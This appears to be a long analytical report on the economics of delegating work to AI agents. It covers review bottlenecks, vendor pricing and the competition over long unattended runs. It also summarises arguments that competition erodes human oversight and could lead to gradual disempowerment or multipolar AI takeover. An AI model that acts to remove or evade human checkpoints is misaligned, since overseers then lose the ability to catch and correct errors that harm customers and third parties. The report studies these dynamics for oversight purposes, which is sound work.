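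In this model, one check covers the whole chain of steps, and adding a step doesn't make the check longer. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do faster. Suppose a data scientist asks an AI model to run an analysis and draft a report. Each step succeeds 90% of the time, and each attempt at the whole job takes ten minutes of the data scientist's time, so the expected total is 12.3 minutes. The job also needs data, which the data scientist can fetch by hand in two minutes, for a total of 14.3 minutes. Giving the fetching to the AI as a separate job would take three minutes to request and check. But if the AI fetches the data as part of the same run, with 95% reliability, it needs no separate check and the expected total is only 13.0 minutes.

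This helps explain why delegation can grow in jumps. Small improvements in AI may change nothing while a firm keeps its existing checkpoints, until one more improvement makes a much longer chain of AI steps worthwhile. The order of the steps also matters. A lecturer's preparation includes several neighbouring steps that suit AI, such as background research and drafting slides, so one check can cover them all. A private tutor does similar tasks between exchanges with a student, which break up the chain. In an MIT Sloan article, Shahidi, one of the economists, advises firms to redesign their workflows around AI instead of inserting it into existing ones. Firms that do this will probably have fewer points at which a person sees intermediate work.

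The empirical evidence is indirect but consistent with the theory. Demirer and colleagues combined a catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, ratings of how well AI could do those tasks, and Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. They found that the steps AI performs tend to be next to each other, and that AI is more likely to perform a similar step in occupations where it also performs the neighbouring steps. However, a GPT model generated the order of the steps in each job, and the data don't show any firm removing a checkpoint.

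The model also depends on the last step being as easy to check after a long chain as after a short one. That is plausible when a test can show whether a program works, but less so for a polished report, where a reader may have to retrace the analysis to discover that the AI fetched the wrong data. In the ten-step example, if a proper final check cost $5 for every step it covered, checking once would cost $73 at 98% reliability, compared with $61 for checking every step. Much of the saving from long chains therefore depends on reviewers not having to retrace the work.

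### Who bears the cost of unchecked work?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to the whole economy by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge quickly lower the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verification can fall. A growing amount of work therefore becomes cheap for agents to do but too expensive for people to check. On this view, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code found customers early partly because people could judge the output in seconds.

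Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use agents for this unchecked work anyway, because each firm keeps the gains while others bear some of the risk. In the ten-step example, suppose a bad action does $1,000 of harm, of which the firm bears $100 and its customers bear $900. At 98% reliability, the firm expects to pay about $43 per task with one check and $61 with ten, including its share of the harm. It will therefore choose one check, which saves it $18 per task and costs its customers an average of $220.

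They also expect reviewers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, which agents are taking over. This argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how closely the cost of verification stays tied to human time. In the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, a computer checked millions of lines that no person had to read. Tomašev and colleagues treat ease of checking as a property of the task, with mathematical proofs at one end and open-ended research at the other. The economic pressure to skip human review should be strongest between these extremes, where agents' work looks finished but nobody can confirm it cheaply.

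Some firms may still prefer to keep people involved. Tomašev and colleagues note that closely monitoring an AI agent on a high-stakes task can cost more than giving the job to a person. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) give another reason in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, the AI's choices match the firm's aims more closely than an employee's do, but the employee can learn useful things about the options by making an effort. An employee who expects the AI to decide has little reason to make that effort. When the firm needs it, the firm is more likely to leave the decision with the employee and may invest less in making the AI reliable. A reviewer whose approval is a formality has the same weak incentive to study the work.

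### From written code to shipped code

If people are the bottleneck, AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of software that reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing and reviewing code. The study combined public records with confidential usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells its Copilot coding tool.

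The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier and had not adopted it. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that the comparison group was also using AI undetected. The economists then compared how much each developer's output changed from their own previous average. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, first for autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, and then for agents that a developer supervises. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

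| Weekly output | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Unsupervised agents added another 34% to commits and another 72% to pull requests, relative to the developer's earlier output. These agents open pull requests themselves, so they add directly to the work waiting for reviewers. With all three kinds of tool together, commits rose by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

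To interpret the pattern, Demirer and colleagues modelled software as a series of stages, each combining the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, at 0.25. A value this far below 1 means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort needed to use it. By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59% if the human effort there stayed the same. The larger increases in the right-hand column suggest that agents can exceed this limit by helping at several stages.

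The increase shrinks from lines of code to releases too consistently to dismiss, but human review may explain only part of this. Agents write wordier code, which inflates the first rows of the table. Each release also counts once regardless of its size, so a team that put twice as many features into each version would show no increase. The study did not measure review time. Its release figures come from a much smaller group of developers and range from almost no increase for Codex to a 29% increase for Claude Code.

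The matching did better when the economists tested it on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, while supervised agents raised them by 109%. But the study covers only public projects, and its last adopters started in December 2025, before the large agent teams of 2026.

Another bottleneck appears once software is released. The number of new iPhone apps each month rose from 30,000–50,000 before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by number of ratings, did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps were poor or users had no time to find them, and faster code review would solve neither problem.

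### Automating the review or limiting the output

A firm whose agents produce more than its staff can check may automate some of the review or hold back the output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that mostly chose automation. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

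By April 2026, the average developer at the company studied was opening about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically.

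Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Even so, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable changes by the same developers.

Given the growth in volume, the number of the company's pull requests that a person reviewed more than doubled, but the number without human review rose roughly ninefold. Automation had let the company add work faster than it added human review, so people reviewed a smaller share of its code.

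He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. These measures are crude, since a security flaw or a confusing design can go unnoticed for months. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the AI that did the work, and so give false confidence. The company had no limits on AI spending and many new projects, so its doubled output may be near the upper end of what other firms can expect.

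The company's spending also suggests that review is not always the larger cost. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, as developers used it far more. The April bill came to about $19 per pull request, enough to pay a $60-an-hour reviewer for 19 minutes. For a small change, the review may have cost the company less than the agent did, even though the review caused the longer delay.

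A firm can keep its human checkpoints by limiting how much its agents produce. Suppose agents open 30 pull requests a day and the staff can properly review 12. The queue grows by 18 a day, and after a working week it holds 90, more than seven days of reviewing. Older changes begin to conflict with newer ones, so agents have to redo some of them. A cap of 12 a day would let the firm merge as much reviewed work, with fewer tokens and no queue. Some of Anthropic's teams set daily limits for this reason. Orosz (2026), in *Ideas*, also argues that developers should slow down, because they are producing at least twice as much code as six months earlier and its quality and reliability are suffering.

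A cap hurts the firm only if the extra 18 changes would have been worth merging without a proper review. Some probably would have been, such as spelling corrections on a help page. A study by He and colleagues recommends that firms decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output. The company they studied had judged its progress by the number of merged pull requests. A cap would have looked like a failure by that measure, and an approval without comment counted as much as a careful review.

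## What do AI companies gain, and does competition force the change?

A firm that caps its agents at 12 pull requests a day may be spending its money wisely, but the company that sells the agents could lose the revenue from the other 18, depending on how it charges. Most AI companies charge by the token or by the month, and some sellers of customer service agents charge for each case the agent closes.

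### Payment by the token

A company that charges by the token earns more when an agent works longer or starts other agents. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of new text read and $40 per million tokens written. Rereading recent text costs $0.20 per million, according to Anthropic's November price list. Suppose that at each step of a run, the agent reads 700 tokens of new text, writes 300 tokens, and rereads everything from the earlier steps.

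| Steps in the run | New text read | Text written | Rereading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.56 | $1.20 | $0.99 | $2.75 |
| 200 | $1.12 | $2.40 | $3.98 | $7.50 |
| 400 | $2.24 | $4.80 | $15.96 | $23.00 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the bill by 2.7, and doubling it again to 400 multiplies the bill by another 3.1. Four separate runs of 100 steps would cost $11, less than half the price of one run of 400. Each reread token is cheap, but the number of them grows with the square of the run's length. Many products slow this growth by shortening old text during a run. The table shows revenue rather than profit, since the vendor must also pay for the extra computing power a longer run needs.

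Cheaper models follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Release-opmerkingen* (2026), the Dutch edition of its release notes, lists GPT-6.1 Sol from September 29 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, for requests of up to 272,000 tokens. OpenAI suggests the model for recurring, long-running work. A test feature also lets developers have the model delegate to subagents, so a single request can use several agents' worth of tokens.

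The largest jobs bring in far more revenue than a subscription. Carlini's compiler cost $20,000 at Anthropic's prices, as much as a thousand monthly subscriptions to OpenAI's $20 plan. Few tasks justify such a bill, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2025, in a passage Willison quotes, that teams of agents make economic sense only when the task is valuable enough to justify their cost.

Price cuts give vendors another reason to look for such tasks. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of the same notes, records an 80% cut in the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from July 30. At the new price, OpenAI must sell five times as many tokens of that model to earn the same revenue. Because people can read only a limited number of chat replies in a day, much of any such increase would probably have to come from agents.

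Vendors don't necessarily profit from wasteful agents, because a customer who compares the cost per solved task can switch to a rival whose agent uses fewer tokens. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.5 partly by saying that it needed significantly fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for comparable results. Vendors gain most if each task becomes cheaper and customers respond by delegating many more tasks.

### Subscriptions and their limits

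A flat monthly fee reverses the incentive, because each extra hour of agent work costs the vendor money and brings in no extra revenue. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed a $20 plan, a $100 plan with five times its usage allowance and a $200 plan with twenty times. Subscribers to the $200 plan paid half as much per unit of allowance as those on the other two. The $20 plan allowed 15 to 80 messages to GPT-5.5 every five hours, depending on the length of the tasks and the size of the codebase.

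Such limits matter more when agents run unattended. Someone who types each request might exhaust two five-hour windows during working hours. An agent that restarted at every reset could use all 4.8 windows in a day, or 2.4 times as much for the same fee, unless a weekly limit stopped it. Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, after some subscribers had kept Claude Code running around the clock. These limits slow delegation, but they protect the vendor's margin and don't give anyone extra time to check the work.

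In August 2026 Anthropic loosened this constraint. Its *Week 33 · August 10–14, 2026* (2026), one of its weekly notes on Claude Code, introduced a checkbox in the desktop app that lets an interrupted session continue when the limit resets. A week later, *Week 34 · August 17–21, 2026* (2026) announced that Claude Code sessions would continue automatically unless the user turned the feature off. The desktop app did not offer the checkbox for the weekly limit, which would otherwise have become a much weaker constraint.

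Anthropic also began to cover a cost of running agents with fewer interruptions. In "auto mode", automated safety checks replace most permission prompts, and these checks no longer count toward subscribers' usage limits, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). On August 14, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans.

Both changes increase the cost of serving a subscriber without increasing the fee, which reduces short-term margins. They make sense if Anthropic expects to attract or keep customers, or to sell some of them a larger plan later. Competition for subscribers can therefore push vendors toward longer unattended runs even when their own pricing discourages it.

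Vendors can remove the conflict by metering usage. On April 2 OpenAI began basing the price of extra Codex usage on tokens instead of an average cost per message. Individual subscribers who reach their limit can buy credits to continue, while large organisations on flexible pricing have no fixed rate limits and use more credits as their usage grows. OpenAI doesn't need to limit these customers to protect its margin, so any limit has to come from their own budgets.

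OpenAI's staff can use Codex without quantity limits. Johnston and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the staff who used it ran agents in parallel at some point in one week of June 2026, compared with about a third of outside users. The lack of limits is only one possible reason for the difference, since the staff also had training, strong encouragement and more experience with the models.

### Payment for each resolved case

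Some sellers of customer service agents pay to run the agent and charge for the result. Intercom, a customer service software company, launched its Fin agent in 2023 and charged 99 cents for each conversation that Fin resolved. If Fin passed the customer to a person, Intercom earned nothing. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more. Intercom could therefore also charge for a conversation in which the customer gave up.

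Suppose another attempt costs the seller 10 cents in tokens, and the seller earns 99 cents if the case is closed. The attempt pays off if it has more than about a 10% chance of closing the case. The business that bought the agent might prefer to bring in a person much sooner, because it could lose an annoyed customer worth hundreds of dollars. But the seller needs the business to renew its contract, which limits how far their interests can diverge.

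This pricing gives the seller no reason to use more tokens than necessary, but it rewards removing people from the process. The table compares the three methods from the seller's side.

| The customer pays for | Effect of a longer run or more agents | Effect of stopping for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Raises revenue | Delays revenue |
| A monthly plan, within its limits | Raises costs but not revenue | Delays or reduces costs |
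| Resolved cases | Raises costs but not revenue | Loses the fee if the person takes over |

Payment by result suits short cases with predictable costs. Long coding tasks are harder to price this way because their token use is unpredictable.

### Does OpenAI describe long tasks as a source of revenue?

OpenAI's June 2026 study of Codex use, by Johnston and colleagues, found a shift toward longer tasks and more agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* treats the study partly as a message to investors before a possible stock market listing, and points out that all the figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

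Neither the study's main text nor the accompanying post, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), presents long tasks as a revenue opportunity. When OpenAI refers in the post to the "economic potential" of agents, it means the work that customers could do with them.

In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Dresser, reports that business customers provide more than 40% of revenue and should match consumers by the end of 2026. In the same passage, Dresser cites Codex's 3 million weekly users as a sign of commercial momentum. This links agents to revenue, but not long tasks in particular. The prices give OpenAI a clear incentive to lengthen runs, but they don't show that it does so in order to sell tokens. The company may simply be responding to what customers ask for.

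Some customers create their own demand for tokens. The Next Web reports that in April Meta introduced an internal leaderboard that ranks teams by token use. A team can move up such a ranking by starting more agents, whether or not anyone needs the results.

### How quickly rivals copy one another

The clearest example of copying is a command called "/goal", which tells a coding agent to keep working until it has met an objective. OpenAI released it on April 30, 2026. According to Noqta's *OpenAI's Codex CLI Adds /goal Command for Long-Horizon Autonomous Coding* (2026), the agent in that version stopped when it judged the work complete or had spent its token budget. Anthropic announced a similar feature about two weeks later in its *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026). Cursor followed on August 19.

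Anthropic and Cursor gave the feature the same name as OpenAI, which suggests copying, although better models could have led all three companies to offer longer runs independently at about the same time. Copying doesn't prove that a company had to follow or lose customers, since companies copy useful ideas in any market.

There is some evidence that customers switch between competing agents. Palazzolo, in *The Unintended Consequences of Codex's Comeback*, reports that many developers switched from Claude Code to Codex, saying that OpenAI had made it better at longer and more complex tasks. This gives Anthropic a reason to improve Claude Code's performance on long tasks. However, the developers praised Codex's abilities, and an agent can get better at long tasks without asking for fewer approvals.

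Several releases arrived within days of one another in mid-August. Cursor's August 19 release lets cloud agents wake at a set time or when something happens in a pull request or Slack conversation. The agents automatically follow the pull requests they open, fix failed tests and respond to comments from other bots. Cursor says its aim is agents that build and ship software "without the need for intervention at each loop". According to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks software releases, an agent can wait up to 180 days and then resume the same conversation.

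Anthropic restarts sessions after a usage limit. It also changed how agents with a goal handle background tasks, so that they check on the tasks after 30 minutes instead of waiting indefinitely. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had removed a cap of 200 subagents per session, which had caused long sessions to refuse new subagents. It kept its limits on delegation depth and on the number of subagents running at once.

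There is less evidence about OpenAI. Moore (2026), in *Weekly AI Dev News Digest*, writes that Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic all extended unattended runs that week, and that each added a prompt asking users what they trust the agent to access. Cursor's own notes don't mention such a prompt. Moore also lists Codex among the products that added project-trust controls. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.151.0-alpha.4* (2026) describes a test version from August 27 with settings for goals, safety warnings during a session and a system for granting access.

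Cursor let users send a correction that the agent reads before its next tool call, and Anthropic let them change permission rules while Claude was working. Both controls depend on someone being there to use them. A trust control can also protect an unattended run. A project folder can contain settings that start other programs, so the agent leaves those settings off until the user has declared the folder safe. This protects only against dangers that the user could judge at the start.

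OpenAI later announced, in the September 10 entry of *Cathetan rilis* (2026), the Javanese edition of its release notes, a service that keeps agent sessions going and recovers them after failures. The same day, it allowed administrators to limit the lifetime of the keys that give programs access to its models. A forgotten agent that relies on a key with a limited lifetime will eventually lose access, even if nobody is monitoring it.

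Companies can quickly remove even the user's choice of whether to continue a task. On October 31, Codex's desktop app began asking users whether to resume work that a crash or shutdown had interrupted. By November 10 it resumed eligible work automatically, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The change applied only to chats on the user's own computer that had been active in the past 24 hours. Anthropic moved from a checkbox to automatic continuation in about a week. Most users probably welcomed both changes, since people usually want their tasks to finish, so the changes are weak evidence of pressure from competitors.

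### Always-on agents from the largest companies

The rivalry extends beyond coding. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) lists always-on agents that companies launched or substantially updated during 2026. Besides OpenClaw and products from Anthropic and OpenAI, it includes Google's Gemini Spark, Amazon Quick, SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, Meta Muse and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot. According to the list, the companies chose different rules for approving risky actions. The list is a machine-written summary of an article by Theodor Dimache, so it is better evidence that many firms entered this market than of how any one product works.

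Competition does not always remove human checkpoints, even for payments, where an agent that can buy without asking would be more convenient. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, introduced a wallet on November 13 for its always-on agents, which it calls dots. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the seller, the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. At launch, OpenAI required this approval for every payment and offered the wallet only to Pro subscribers.

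AI companies would also have good reason to move agents off people's own computers even without competition. In the description of a talk for Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), two Cursor engineers explain that agents on a developer's machine compete for its resources and stall at one or two tasks at a time. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solves this and lets agents test their work. By May, such agents produced more than 30% of the pull requests that Cursor merged internally.

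### Training models to work in groups

Until recently, developers mostly organised teams of agents through the software around the model. Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer, Agents* is for someone to design that software, including how agents remember things and communicate. The listing also mentions adjusting the model, but not training several copies together.

A later version, Anthropic's *Staff+ Research Scientist, Multi-Agent*, offers a salary of $500,000 to $850,000 to a researcher who would build environments for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. In these environments, groups of Claudes would learn to solve problems together efficiently. Anthropic wants Claude to be as effective and safe as possible in large groups, and calls this training a new way to scale "test time compute", the computing power a model uses while it works on a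 request.

The research has an obvious commercial use, because more computing power per request usually means more tokens to sell. It could also save customers money, since agents that had trained together might duplicate less work than the groups that built Anthropic's fantasy games. A job listing shows only what a company hopes to achieve, and the research may not succeed. If it does, models could become much better at deciding for themselves when to start other agents, and developers would have less need to write the rules for delegation.

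### The argument that firms must remove people or lose

Several researchers argue that competition makes this kind of delegation hard to resist. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applies evolutionary theory to AI. Natural selection requires variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers produce many versions, build new ones on the most successful, and drop those that customers don't want. If firms do better when their AIs act without waiting for people, such AIs will spread, even if nobody intends it. A cautious developer who refuses to take part may only leave more of the market to others.

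The AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the argument more concrete in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many AI systems and companies share power, instead of one system taking control. In his story, companies gradually automate management. The more automated ones make decisions and negotiate deals faster, so they win business from the others. Eventually they trade mainly with one another, and people can no longer tell whether the resulting economy serves them. Critch calls the process "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on any particular company, since a competitor takes the place of any that stops.

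*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains why the loss might be hard to reverse. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and voters. As AI takes over more of people's work, they have less reason to serve them. Together, these replacements weaken the public's ability to object, even when each one makes sense for the firm.

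Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute that the pressure is unstoppable in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish improvements in AI from its adoption, which depends on how fast organisations can change their procedures, train staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. They also argue that poorly controlled AI is usually bad business, since a firm that deploys an error-prone system will lose money and customers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but still expect the speed of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

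### What the prices and releases support

The strongest evidence is about how vendors behave. Vendors that charge by the token earn more when customers delegate more, and companies copied one another's tools for long runs within weeks or months. Anthropic also lengthened runs on flat-fee plans, where the extra work costs it money. This fits the structural argument that competition forces deeper delegation, but that argument also requires customers who remove people from the work to outcompete those who don't.

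The ten-step example illustrates how large that advantage might be. With an agent that succeeds at 98% of steps, a firm that checks every step pays $61 per job, while a rival that checks once at the end pays $18. The first firm would struggle to compete on price, but a firm that checks twice pays only $22. Competition therefore pushes firms hard to cut from ten checks to about two, but much less to go below two, unless the market is so tight that a $4 difference per job decides which firms survive.

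Suppose the rival drops its last check as well. It now pays $10 per job, but about 18% of its jobs contain an error. Dropping the check saves money only if each faulty job costs the firm less than about $46 in refunds, repairs and lost customers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because many business errors cost more than that. At 99.9% reliability per step, however, only 1% of jobs contain an error, and dropping the check saves money unless each faulty job costs more than about $517. Better agents weaken the business case for human review, even when the rare remaining errors are serious.

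These thresholds include only the costs that fall on the firm, and those can depend heavily on regulators. For example, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian and California suspended the company's permit. Poor control hurt Cruise's business partly because the state intervened. If a customer bears the cost of a mistake and never discovers what caused it, the firm has much less reason to prevent the next one.

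A case at Asana suggests that firms can keep people involved without losing to competitors. Asana had estimated that rewriting a large set of software tests would take at least five years and cost about $6 million. Moore, citing OpenAI's account, reports that up to four agents finished the job in two weeks for about $12,000, following instructions five sentences long. An engineer checked the work twice a day and reviewed every change before it went into the code. Even if the original estimate was several times too high, Asana got nearly all of the saving while keeping human review. OpenAI chose to publish this success, and software tests are unusually easy to check, so the same arrangement may be slower elsewhere.

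But Palazzolo also reports that OpenAI's employees were making so many code changes that they caused outages in the company's internal systems. OpenAI suffered the harm itself, so it had a strong reason to fix the problem, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

The pace of adoption also supports their view, although a determined organisation can move very fast. Anthropic took two weeks to match OpenAI's goal command, but by June only 17% of organisational users active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous 28 days, according to Johnston and colleagues, so organisations may set the pace. At OpenAI, however, functions such as legal and recruiting raised Codex's share of their AI output from about 20% to 75% within a month, during a company-wide push with training sessions.

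Vendors have also limited their agents' autonomy while competing hard. Anthropic turned off nested subagents by default in July, and OpenAI required approval for payments in November. Both limits protected the company as well as its users. Runaway subagents would use up costly computing power on flat-fee plans, and unwanted purchases would lead to complaints and disputes with banks. The structural argument is stronger where a checkpoint protects only third parties, because neither the vendor nor its customer loses much by removing it.

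## How far do people delegate in practice?

JetBrains (2026), which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July. It found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. But these figures don't distinguish a developer who watches one agent rename a variable from one who leaves a dozen agents running overnight. Companies that sell agents, or tools for measuring them, keep usage records that can distinguish these cases. Several have published summaries, but each chose which figures to release.

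### How long do agents work before they stop?

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied millions of interactions. It measured the length of each Claude Code turn, which starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable.

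The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A developer who sends Claude 50 messages a day would see a turn that long about once every four working weeks. The 99.9th percentile then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of people and tasks, and because many users went from holiday hobby projects back to narrower work tasks.

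Counting turns understates the importance of long runs. If 990 turns last a minute each and ten last an hour each, the ten long ones are 1% of the turns but 38% of the agent's working time. A percentile also doesn't show growth in the number of turns. The number of very long turns probably rose in early 2026 even as the percentile fell, because there were twice as many users.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides a partial check from outside Anthropic. Jellyfish, which sells software that measures the work of engineering teams, analysed Claude Code records from its customers in the spring of 2026. The median session lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th was 94 minutes. One minute is the shortest time Jellyfish's formula can produce, so the true median may be lower. The long times include waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because it was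 waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish, and another repeated a check every ten minutes and produced nothing.

Jellyfish describes long runs as more productive. The longest 0.1% of turns produced about 20 times as many commits and 11 times as many merged pull requests as turns below the 90th percentile. But the longest turns lasted around 90 minutes or more, while most of the others lasted a few minutes at most, so they probably produced less per minute.

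Turn length is a weak proxy for autonomy for other reasons as well. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as fast, which could shorten a 60-minute turn to 24 minutes without any change in the task or the supervision. A lead agent that splits a job among subagents may also finish sooner, even though the user has delegated more. Turn length also doesn't measure supervision, since a person may watch all of a 45-minute turn or leave during a five-minute one. The Anthropic chart covers only interactive sessions, so it probably leaves out jobs that start on a timer with nobody present.

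### Could agents already do more than people let them?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. If this is right, delegation could grow a great deal even without better models. The study offers three pieces of evidence:

- The longest turns lengthened smoothly. If the models' abilities had been the limit, the length should have jumped with each new release. Steady growth suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.
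- Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's own staff doubled. Over the same months, the average number of times a person intervened fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.
- METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Even the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes.

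The comparison with METR's estimate is the weakest of the three. The five hours measure how long a person would need, and a model may do the same work in 20 minutes, so a 42-minute turn could cover work that would take a person more than five hours. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. A 50% success rate is also too low for many purposes. A firm delegating such tasks would need, on average, two attempts and two reviews per finished job. It might sensibly give the agent shorter tasks, even though the model could sometimes complete longer ones.

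The evidence on smooth growth is mixed. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads the same chart as showing a dip when the number of users jumped and a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Jellyfish found that the 99.9th percentile run length for Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after the model's release. By late April it had settled near 90 minutes, within the 70 to 100 minutes usual for Opus 4.6. New models therefore seem to lengthen the longest runs, at least while people are trying them out. The return to the old range fits Anthropic's view better, since a more capable model didn't lead to lasting growth in run length.

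Results from Anthropic's staff show that people can intervene less while success improves. But the models and the product were also improving during those months, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from ability that had gone unused and how much from new ability. Models probably do have some unused ability, because many users start with cautious settings and change them slowly. Nobody has measured how many more mistakes would follow if users handed over everything the models can do.

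A vendor that believes in an overhang can increase usage without a better model, for example by showing fewer permission prompts or restarting interrupted sessions automatically. Anthropic did both in August.

### How do people supervise as they gain experience?

New users of Claude Code tend to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets Claude act without permission prompts, in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

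That is plausible, but the comparison is partly between different kinds of users. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have quit long before that. Claude Code also required approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from users finding a setting they had wanted from the start.

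The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns as users gain experience is weaker evidence of close monitoring than it appears. If experienced users' turns were 80% longer, the number of interruptions per hour would be the same. People also interrupt for reasons other than mistakes. They supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they gave the agent context or corrections mid-turn in about 3% of turns.

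Claude also stops by itself, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of the stops that Anthropic classified, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These questions give the user a chance to intervene, and their frequency depends on the vendor's training as well as the user's settings. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, although some of its questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

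For agents that other companies build on Claude, the study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the service through which outside software uses its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified each call from its context:

- 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a need for human approval.
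- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This can happen when a transcript includes a customer's message that the agent is only analysing. The figure may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review the finished work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

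The 0.8% is the share of individual actions that were irreversible, and a long run contains many actions. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, 55% of runs with 100 tool calls would include at least one (1 − 0.992^100). In reality they must be much more common in some jobs than in others. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, where agents mostly read and edit files, so the average is a poor guide to how often an agent that handles refunds takes irreversible actions.

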